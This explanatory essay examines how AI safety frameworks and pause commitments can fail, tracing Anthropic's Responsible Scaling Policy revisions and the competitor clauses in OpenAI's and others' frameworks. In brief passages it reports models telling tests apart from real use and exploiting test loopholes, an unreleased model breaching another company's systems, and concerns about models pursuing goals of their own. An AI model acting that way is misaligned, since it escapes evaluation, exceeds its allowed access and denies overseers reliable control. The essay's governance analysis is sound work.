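# How AI safety commitments and frameworks plan for their own failure

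## What it means for a safety commitment to state how it could fail

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, and some of the governments that oversee them, have made public promises about what they will do if those systems become dangerous. They have promised to test models before release, to guard them against theft, to pay for safety research and, in the strongest cases, to stop work. Companies put most of their detailed promises in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities it regards as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when it finds them. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and by December 2025 twelve frameworks were public, by the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and it put forward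 the idea of such policies in 2023.)

Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise called an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, described its form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to implement them. X is the capability threshold. A promise to stop training or releasing models while the safeguards are missing is a pause commitment.

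In Karnofsky's worked example, the threshold is a model that can coach a malicious person through building and releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with a substantial chance of success. He roughly specifies a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and says "substantial" might mean better than one in ten. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it run) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. It needs both safeguards because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's training to refuse. A developer that can't provide both should neither release nor keep such a model, which in practice probably means pausing development once tests show that the threshold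 is near.

People who disagree about the danger can still agree on the commitment, which is part of its appeal. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away, or will never arrive, loses little by signing because they would expect only to have to run some tests.

### Safeguards, exits and amendments

A developer can write down three quite different things about how such a promise might come to nothing.

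A safety commitment can describe how its safeguards could fail technically. In the weapons example, users might find a jailbreak (a pattern of dialogue that gets a model to break its own rules), a thief might take the weights, or the tests might miss the capability altogether. In its framework, as METR quotes it, OpenAI acknowledges that any one-time test of a model gives only a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. This is a reason to act before the tests show that a model has clearly crossed the threshold.

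A developer can also state when it will stop following its policy. Such an escape clause can apply even if the safeguards work. Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments include one, along the lines of "We may cease adhering to these commitments" if someone not bound by them is close to building more capable models. He worried that careful developers would otherwise hold back while careless ones took the lead.

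Finally, a safety commitment can set out how it may change. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison addressed this, though often briefly. Magic, a smaller developer, required its board to approve changes to the thresholds, with input from outside advisers. Microsoft required a review by its Chief Responsible AI Officer and promised to publish updates "where appropriate". OpenAI described its framework as a living document, with changes going through its ordinary decision-making.

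The technical weaknesses and the escape clause are both failure conditions, meaning stated circumstances in which a commitment would no longer work or be kept. An amendment procedure usually isn't one, because it specifies who may change the commitment but not what would lead them to change it.

If a developer promises to pause when its model crosses a threshold, but may also rewrite the policy whenever it likes, with immediate effect, then it has promised only to pause if it hasn't changed its mind by then. The right to rewrite is an escape clause that states no condition, which makes the commitment weaker than one with a written escape clause. A developer that reserves the right to drop its commitment if a rival pulls ahead has at least implied that it will keep it if no rival does, and outsiders can hold it to that.

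So far, the law does little to address this. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but it lets them change those frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for a changelog that gives the reasons for each update. The EU's AI Office receives the new text within five business days, but signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where assessing or reducing systemic risk requires one. Neither rule keeps the old pause commitment in force while people debate the new one.

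There is a reasonable case for letting developers amend their frameworks freely. Karnofsky called the whole enterprise "experimenting and prototyping", and expected many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 to look ill-conceived within a year or two. A developer that couldn't amend its framework would be stuck with its early mistakes, including some rules that were too lax. But a developer can keep the power to correct errors while making it harder to use that power to escape its commitments. It could delay any loosening by some months, or judge a model already in testing by the rules that applied when testing began. At a minimum, it could keep a usable record of its changes. Anthropic does this to a modest extent in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which archives the wording of safety goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed, with the date it set each one.

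### What has to go right for a pause

A pause commitment works only if the developer detects the danger, the people in charge accept the finding, they don't rewrite the rule before it applies, and the work stops when someone gives the order.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Developers can compensate with a buffer, triggering the safeguards when a model gets near the threshold. Even so, Karnofsky doubted that anyone could ever fully rule out that a given model has a dangerous capability.

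Accepting evidence of failure takes judgement, because the evidence is rarely clear. In August 2026, OpenAI's preliminary tests of a model named Astra could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in the company's framework. OpenAI did not wait for a final determination before pausing the Astra work that fell short of its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The same framework would have permitted a less cautious reading, because an internal safety group only makes recommendations, while the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

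Developers tend to revise their frameworks just when the frameworks start to constrain them, for both good and bad reasons. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework that August, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. OpenAI presented the rewrite as part of a tightening, so the timing alone doesn't show whether it weakened the framework. In an earlier revision, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework to handle it through other policies. It published general criteria for which risks belonged in the framework, and nothing suggests that it was dodging a particular test result. But after that revision, no finding about persuasion could trigger a pause under the framework.

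Stopping thousands of automated jobs takes some engineering. OpenAI now claims it can cut off further model output in its research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report of November 2026. That ability only helps if someone is willing to use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the companies in question, lists whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back among the factors that decide whether people lose control of it.

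Now put some numbers on the four links. They are invented, and there is little to estimate them from, since Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks remain limited. Say the developer detects the danger with probability 0.8, its leaders accept the finding with probability 0.8, they leave the rule alone with probability 0.7, and the work stops when ordered with probability 0.9. Then the chance that the pause happens is

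0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.40

The commitment fails more often than it works, even though no single link looks bad. If all four links were raised to 90% reliability, the whole chain would still hold only 66% of the time. For the chain to hold 90% of the time, each link would have to hold about 97% of the time.

### Why the links fail together

Multiplying like this assumes that the links are independent, but they aren't, because pausing loses a company money and competitive position, and that pressure affects every link. A team in a hurry spends less time drawing out what a model can do. Its managers interpret ambiguous results favourably, start to see the rule as outdated, and delay the order to stop until after the launch. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises an argument by Jonas Schuett, a governance researcher, who concluded that the high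 cost of pausing gives developers strong incentives to comply only superficially. Karnofsky also said that, in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

This has a slightly counterintuitive effect on the 0.40. Suppose that half of all cases arise under low commercial pressure and half under high pressure, and that each link's probability still averages to the number used above.

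| Link | Low pressure | High pressure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer detects the danger | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Leaders accept the finding | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Leaders leave the rule alone | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Work stops when ordered | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| All four hold | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The overall figure rises from 0.40 to 0.50 because when failures cluster, they spoil fewer separate occasions. Once one step has failed, further failures on the same occasion make no difference. But the average is misleading, because a model that crosses a dangerous threshold is probably also unusually capable and valuable. Most of the cases for which a pause commitment exists will therefore fall in the high-pressure column, where the pause happens about one time in six.

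Pressure can also move from one link to the next. Say outside testers make a finding very hard to dispute, and acceptance rises from 0.8 to 0.95. Leaders who can no longer quarrel with the result have more reason to change the rule, and if the chance that they leave it alone drops from 0.7 to 0.6, the total comes to 0.41. The developer has bought better testing and hardly improved the odds of a pause. (These numbers are as invented as the others. The point is only that repairing one link needn't help much while the next one is open.)

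### Four ways of breaking down

When a commitment does break down, it matters how, because the remedies differ.

Sometimes a commitment fails because of an error. The people involved mean to keep it and think they are keeping it, but a test or safeguard doesn't do what they believed. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely only on sandboxing (running models in sealed-off computing environments). Failure modelling, which means working out in advance how a plan could break down and what would follow, is well suited to errors. So are exercises such as the premortem, in which planners assume that their plan has failed and explain why.

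Erosion is a slower process in which the developer weakens the commitment revision by revision, and no one ever announces that it is over. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, documents revisions that made commitments vaguer or weaker without explanation. Readers can detect these changes only by comparing the old text with the new.

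When a company openly abandons a commitment, outsiders can at least see it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, questioned the sense of unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A company may still pause after dropping such a promise, but outsiders lose any basis for expecting it to. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

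A commitment can fail because outside conditions change, even if whoever made it follows it exactly. Karnofsky expected dangerous capabilities to get cheaper over time, which would bring in more developers and make it less likely that all of them follow the same practices. An agreement among the leading companies in one year could then cover only a small part of the danger a few years later. Commitments that fail this way are often abandoned, and an escape clause about competitors is an attempt to specify in advance when that is allowed.

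### Questions for any commitment

The value of a stated failure condition depends on what people outside the company can do with it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows a test of accountability from the scholar Mark Bovens. It requires that outsiders can observe the conduct, that a competent body can demand that the actor justify it, and that this body can impose consequences. The test becomes four questions when adapted to promises about AI.

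The first test of a safety commitment is whether it contains a failure condition. A bare right to update the policy doesn't count, because it leaves the circumstances open. The second is whether outsiders can observe the condition. Everyone can see a rival's public release, but outsiders mostly have to guess at a rival's progress in training. The third is who decides that the condition is met. If the same executive would bear the consequences of a pause, the pressure in the table above falls on one person. The fourth is what follows once the condition is met: a halt, a substitute safeguard, an explanation to the public, or simply the end of the promise.

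## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the pause it promised until 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The policy included a pause commitment for almost two and a half years, until Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026. Earlier versions had named some circumstances in which the company might relax its rules, so readers can compare those with the circumstances in which it dropped the pause commitment.

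### METR's escape clause

In the same month, METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed five parts for such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. A developer should state which capabilities would make further scaling (making systems more capable by any route) unsafe, what protections it would need, which tests would give early warning, and its readiness to pause. Fifth, it should let outsiders check that it is keeping its commitments, and avoid rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

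METR warned that responsible scaling policies could backfire if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones went ahead as fast as they could. The policies would then do nothing about the risk, or might even add to it. METR therefore suggested an exception that would, in some scenarios, let a developer continue scaling. The developer would have to believe that the risks from other developers' continued scaling were unacceptably high, and to have exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would still have to work with governments on limits that would bind every developer, including itself.

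A developer that invoked the exit clause would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to acknowledge that the catastrophic risks were immediate and that its own systems were among the causes.

This clause is a pretty good failure condition because it describes the circumstances and specifies the developer's obligations to everyone else once they arise. It is weaker on who decides, since the developer alone judges how dangerous its rivals are, on evidence that outsiders mostly can't see. The disclosure requirement helps, because a company that wants to use the clause as an excuse has to announce that it is endangering the public, which few would do lightly.

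However, METR called for this announcement only when a developer invokes the clause, not when it rewrites its policy.

Karnofsky defended escape clauses on similar grounds in his 2024 primer, adding that nobody can fully enforce any set of safeguards across a global industry. He saw this as a problem for nearly every way of reducing AI risk except racing ahead and hoping for the best, not as a special objection to if-then commitments. He referred readers to METR for detailed wording, but his own one-sentence sample is much looser. It applies when a rival outside the commitments is close to building more capable models, whether or not those models would be dangerous, and it imposes no duties. A developer could therefore leave because it is about to lose its lead, whereas METR's clause lets it leave because others' scaling has already become intolerably risky.

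### The texts from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic built its policy on AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which are sets of safeguards that get stricter as models get more capable. The policy spelled out ASL-2 and ASL-3, but Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them. If a model reached the next level before the safeguards for that level were ready, the company would pause.

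The 2023 text had a narrow exception, which Williams and Freund quote in a footnote to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and if AI would help with the defence. A rival that was merely ahead, or merely careless, wouldn't have qualified.

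Version 2.0, in October 2024, made it much easier for Anthropic to justify lowering its safeguards. A footnote said Anthropic might do so if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In return, Anthropic would invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation. The new wording did not require an emergency or a bad actor. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still lists eleven "most notable changes" from that revision, but the broader exception is not among them. Judged by the changelog, this was a silent revision, meaning a material change to a commitment that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify.

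Anthropic was more forthcoming about its lapses. In a review of its first year under the policy, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had skipped basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that in one domain the tests weren't designed to establish the safety buffer the policy called for. It judged the added risk minimal, which seems fair. But some of the remedies loosened the rules. Anthropic extended the longest interval between tests from three months to six, and it dropped the fixed buffer because it didn't think the science could support one.

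The policy first placed a heavy burden on Anthropic in May 2025, when the company activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its newest models posed little weapons risk. That month, version 2.2 made the ASL-3 security requirement easier to meet just as it came due, by no longer requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued, reasonably, that the weapons scenario involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft, and that only a few employees would be able to steal the weights anyway.

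Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a summary that calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Anyone who read only the summary would think the promise was unconditional, but a footnote made it depend on competitors.

### When version 3.0 would still delay work

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, completely rewrote the policy. Anthropic divided its old commitments into plans it would carry out whatever other companies did, and recommendations for the whole industry that it wouldn't promise to follow alone. The plans include keeping the ASL-3 protections, so nothing already in place got weaker. The recommendations include security strong enough to keep state-backed attackers away from model weights, and the standard the pause was based on, a strong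 argument that the risk is contained.

The pause remains only in an appendix about competitors. The appendix applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in version 3.0 as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic would delay work in two situations.

In one scenario, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and "we have clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay development and release until it has that argument. This commitment ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

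In the other case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until, as far as it can tell, its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

(There is also a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but Anthropic won't necessarily delay anything for that.)

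Suppose a model has crossed the relevant threshold and the safeguards aren't ready. The old and new rules then compare as follows.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival is close | Pause | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| Strong evidence that every rival near this level has contained the risk | Pause | Delay until safeguards match theirs |
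| A rival is about to cross without equivalent safeguards | May lower safeguards, and must press the US government to act | No duty to delay |
| Too little evidence to tell | Pause | No duty to delay |

The bottom row probably matters most, because companies guard their unreleased work. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. The old rule kept the pause in force when Anthropic was unsure about its rivals, but the new one lets it continue. Williams and Freund describe this reversal as a change of baseline from strong safeguards, which the company would lower if others fell short, to weaker ones, which it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

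Anthropic's policy keeps parts of the disclosure duty that METR had proposed. Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to acknowledge in it when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. It may still go ahead on grounds of marginal risk, here meaning the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. If it does so while the risk across the industry is high, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected the decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These disclosures would be public, though redacted, whereas METR had asked developers to tell their staff, boards and governments.

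Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether work goes ahead. The officer is Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must also approve the report, which is a real check on the excuse that rivals are just as bad. But the same two officials who would have to order a delay also propose changes to the policy, so they can propose to abolish the duty to delay. The board approves changes after consulting the trust.

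### The policy in force, and a threshold crossed

Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, was still the newest on Anthropic's public list in mid-November, so it is probably the one in force in December. It has the same conditions for delay as version 3.0. Since April the text has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, and the current wording is that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic was always free to pause, and this wording doesn't commit it to pausing.

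Anthropic also revised the definition of the threshold in April and July, each time resolving an ambiguity in a way that made the threshold harder to reach. In April it specified that AI must double the rate at which capabilities improve, and that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't count. In July it decided that the threshold also wouldn't be crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slowed it down so much that overall progress stayed constant or declined. Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits has "proven difficult to operationalize".

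Four months later the company reached it anyway. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed METR's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further. She thought that, given the evidence and the policy's wording, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November Anthropic made the determination itself, in a filing for its stock market listing. In the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based its finding on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed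 in current models. A day earlier it had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it didn't think had met the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain.

The appendix should apply here, since its first scenario covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". A delay would follow only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor is close, or strong evidence that every competitor that is close is safe, and neither sounds easy to get. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic did delay training its next model, but Amodei called that step proactive, as Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports.

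### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses while others press on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. METR had made nearly the same argument in 2023. But even in the July 2026 text, Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" and that it only looked likely enough to prepare for.

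When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it described three more difficulties. One was that the thresholds were much blurrier than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but those results were ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial finished. A company that isn't sure whether it has crossed a threshold will struggle to persuade a government that everyone should stop there.

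In Anthropic's view, government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level in the US.

Some of the safeguards were also beyond what any single company could achieve. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers its own security standard for stopping the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" to meet. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for that, because few outsiders would have noticed.

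Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, gave another reason for it. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down unilaterally, which would have hurt the company badly and, he thought, done the public little good. He felt enormous pressure inside the company to conclude that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

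This first-hand testimony supports the worry that the cost of a pause affects the detection of danger as well as the response to it. One episode fits that worry rather well. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an affirmative case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed that threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a single, higher one and dropped the commitment to write the affirmative case.

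The timing of the rewrite was probably not as bad as it looks. Karnofsky had been pushing for it since February 2025, and Anthropic published a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6 even though the old threshold did not require one.

His remedy was to stop requiring a pause when a dangerous capability is found, so that people have less reason to avoid admitting it. The November declaration gives this some support, since Anthropic did announce that it had met its most serious threshold. It also shows the remedy's limits, because by then the announcement no longer committed the company to stopping. Another remedy would have been to keep the pause but have an outside body, rather than the people it would affect, decide when a model has crossed the line. Anthropic has moved partway toward this. It will seek external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has significant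 redactions, and the trust can now request a review at any time. The executives still make the decisions, though, and the reviewers' role is to comment.

### Why not wait and use the exit?

Anthropic could have kept its promise until a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and then invoked the footnote in the old policy. Williams and Freund dislike this option because the company would be tempted to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also dislike a real pause, which would leave Anthropic behind its competitors. They prefer what Anthropic did, which was to drop the promise, explain why, and add more transparency, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they changed their minds after a closer look, especially because they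 thought the Risk Reports and a new public roadmap of safety goals would make the company more transparent. Losing the pause troubled them less than it troubled others, since they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and the footnote had made the promise conditional.

Karnofsky also objected that waiting would have made staff work from two incompatible plans, one built on achievable goals and one on whatever would make the risk very low. He doubted that invoking the exit would alarm anybody. He expects a long period when a developer can't show that its models are safe and can't convince others that they are dangerous. A company that declared an emergency then would look deluded, he thinks, and other developers would mostly learn that they can scrap such commitments once they become inconvenient.

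The point about the grey zone is serious, and it counts against METR's clause as well as Anthropic's. METR assumed that a developer would know when the risks had become immediate and could say so credibly. If the evidence stays murky until very late, a clause that requires such a declaration may never be used. The point about other developers is weaker, since they can draw the same lesson from a promise that a company removes early. Williams and Freund worry about this because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding the Risk Reports.

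Anthropic describes the goals in its roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments. One was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty. Anthropic reported reaching this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, which gives some support to Karnofsky's theory that people work harder towards a target they can hit. Still, the goals don't replace a pause commitment, because missing a goal embarrasses the company but doesn't require it to hold back a model.

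### Did Anthropic break its word?

The rewrite set off a long public argument, and people were angriest about what they had been led to believe. One critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. He had been pressing them about a supposed promise not to push forward the state of the art. As he remembers it, they answered that any such promise was vague, but that the policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it. Another critic wrote that people had chosen careers because of the pause. In this critic's view, everyone expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but hardly anyone expected it to remove the if-then structure altogether. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin was still raising the complaint that autumn, when he included the abandoned commitments in a list of objections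 to the company's conduct. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the list.

Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He had thought of the original as a first draft. He accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but he was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who promised what to whom. He couldn't recall coming across such promises himself.

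The texts partly support each side. Karnofsky is right that the promise was never unconditional, and Anthropic did not promise to pause regardless of its competitors. The footnotes included an exception in the first version and a much wider one in the second.

But the critics are right that the documents read as binding. In its own summary, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy. An edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* from before the rewrite has a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". When Anthropic widened the exception in 2024, its changelog entry included the phrase "maintaining our commitment" but did not mention the change to the exception. If employees described the policy as binding, they were repeating the way Anthropic presented it.

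More important, the exception doesn't cover what happened. It applied if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. By Anthropic's own account, the situation in which pausing alone would do harm hadn't arrived. The company instead used its general power to amend the policy. That power had no conditions and carried none of the duties that METR had attached to leaving. Anthropic didn't have to tell anyone that its scaling was unsafe, and Karnofsky didn't believe that it was unsafe.

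There is no good evidence that Anthropic breached the policy in February 2026 by training or releasing a model that the old text would have prohibited. It withdrew the promise before it came due, for reasons that went well beyond its published exceptions. Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what one thinks a public commitment is for. If a commitment is a statement of current plans, the company did nothing wrong by updating it. But if other people are supposed to be able to rely on it, the right to amend it at any time made it meaningless from the start, and Anthropic should have said so in the first sentence.

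### A promise that depended on the law

One defender of the rewrite made a different argument. Critics had been quoting an older statement of his about how clearly the policy spelled out the conditions for a pause. (The surviving copy of the exchange doesn't name the commenters.) He stood by it as a description of the text at the time. But he also said he had always been clear that such policies were meant to do most of their good by turning into regulation. Since that had become extremely unlikely, he thought Anthropic was right to switch to an approach based on transparency.

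In 2023, METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and didn't intend them as a substitute for regulation. Anthropic has since said it had hoped governments would be helping with the hardest safeguards by the time its models needed them.

Although Anthropic hoped governments would act, none of the exceptions that Williams and Freund quote from the earlier policies lets it withdraw because they haven't. The 2024 footnote mentions regulation only as something the company would ask for after lowering its safeguards. Anthropic could have stated that the pause depended on regulation, for example by saying it would reconsider the pause if no law required comparable safeguards of its competitors by the time a model neared ASL-4. Readers who thought such a law unlikely would then have known in 2023 how far to rely on the promise. The condition would also have been unusually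 easy to check, because anyone can look up whether a law has passed, while a rival's training progress is hidden from outsiders.

Because nobody specified how much regulation would be enough, people can't agree on whether enough arrived. Another participant in the argument pointed out that under the EU's Code of Practice developers go ahead only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable, and that California and New York require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This leaves open what further law would have kept the old commitments in place. Karnofsky held that no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under stated conditions.

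The company can influence whether a condition like this is met. Several critics objected to treating political will as a given, when Anthropic is one of the few organisations that could change it. Williams and Freund accept most of the company's reasoning, but they also think it has done less to get stronger rules than that reasoning implies it should. METR had anticipated the problem by making intensive advocacy a precondition for leaving the commitment. Anthropic left by amending its policy, so it never had to show that it had tried hard enough.

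## Clauses that relax safeguards when a competitor does

Other companies besides Anthropic have tied their safeguards to those of their rivals. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen published safety frameworks in October 2025 for their GovAI policy brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. At least six of the companies behind them compared their own risk with that of competitors' models, explicitly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A framework contains a competitor clause if the comparison lets the company weaken its safeguards because of what a rival has done.

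These clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds compared with a baseline. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a large biological attack in a given year is 1% in a world without AI, 1.5% with the models already on the market, and 1.6% once a company releases a new one. The new model's marginal risk is 0.6 percentage points compared with a world without AI, but only 0.1 points compared with the existing market. Both numbers are correct, so a company that chooses the market as its baseline can report a marginal risk one-sixth as large.

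Marginal risk is often a sensible measure because catastrophes are rare and leave little data. Nobody can estimate the absolute risk with much confidence, but comparing the risk in two situations may be feasible. The baseline can be what people manage unaided, the tools of some past year, or the company's own previous model. A competitor's model is a stranger choice, because the standard falls whenever the competitor gets careless. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. European transport regulation has the opposite principle, that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

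### Why a company might want such a clause

OpenAI and Anthropic have both justified their clauses by arguing, roughly, that strict safeguards at one company achieve little if a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, and that the company could spend the money and time on something that would make people safer. None of the six companies wrote in its framework that it was worried about falling behind, but Williams and colleagues suspect that this worry was also a reason for the clauses.

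The argument for relaxing safeguards when a competitor does is strongest when the competitor has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall them. It is also stronger if dangerous capabilities spread quickly. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI expects that advanced cyber capability won't stay with a few leading American companies for long.

Biosecurity offers a partial precedent for these clauses. A laboratory adds relatively little risk by working with a virus that several others already handle, and much more by starting on a new pathogen. But these laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, and they can't decide for themselves to relax their containment because they judge their neighbours' to be poor.

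### What OpenAI would have to establish

The version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* adopted in April 2025 has the most detailed competitor clause. The company's first framework, from 2023, had no such clause.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability in the framework: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold and a more serious Critical one. A model is High in biology and chemistry, for instance, if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and a Critical model needs them during development as well.

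OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a given risk area if another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its own safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's.

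OpenAI promises to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to share information supporting its claim that it is still more protective than the rival. It doesn't promise to name the rival, publish the evidence that the rival crossed the threshold, or give notice before relaxing its safeguards.

OpenAI's clause is considerably stricter than the footnote Anthropic adopted in October 2024, which applied even if a rival was only about to cross a threshold and didn't require Anthropic to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI was also more open about the change, saying in its announcement of the new version that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line, including from Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk.

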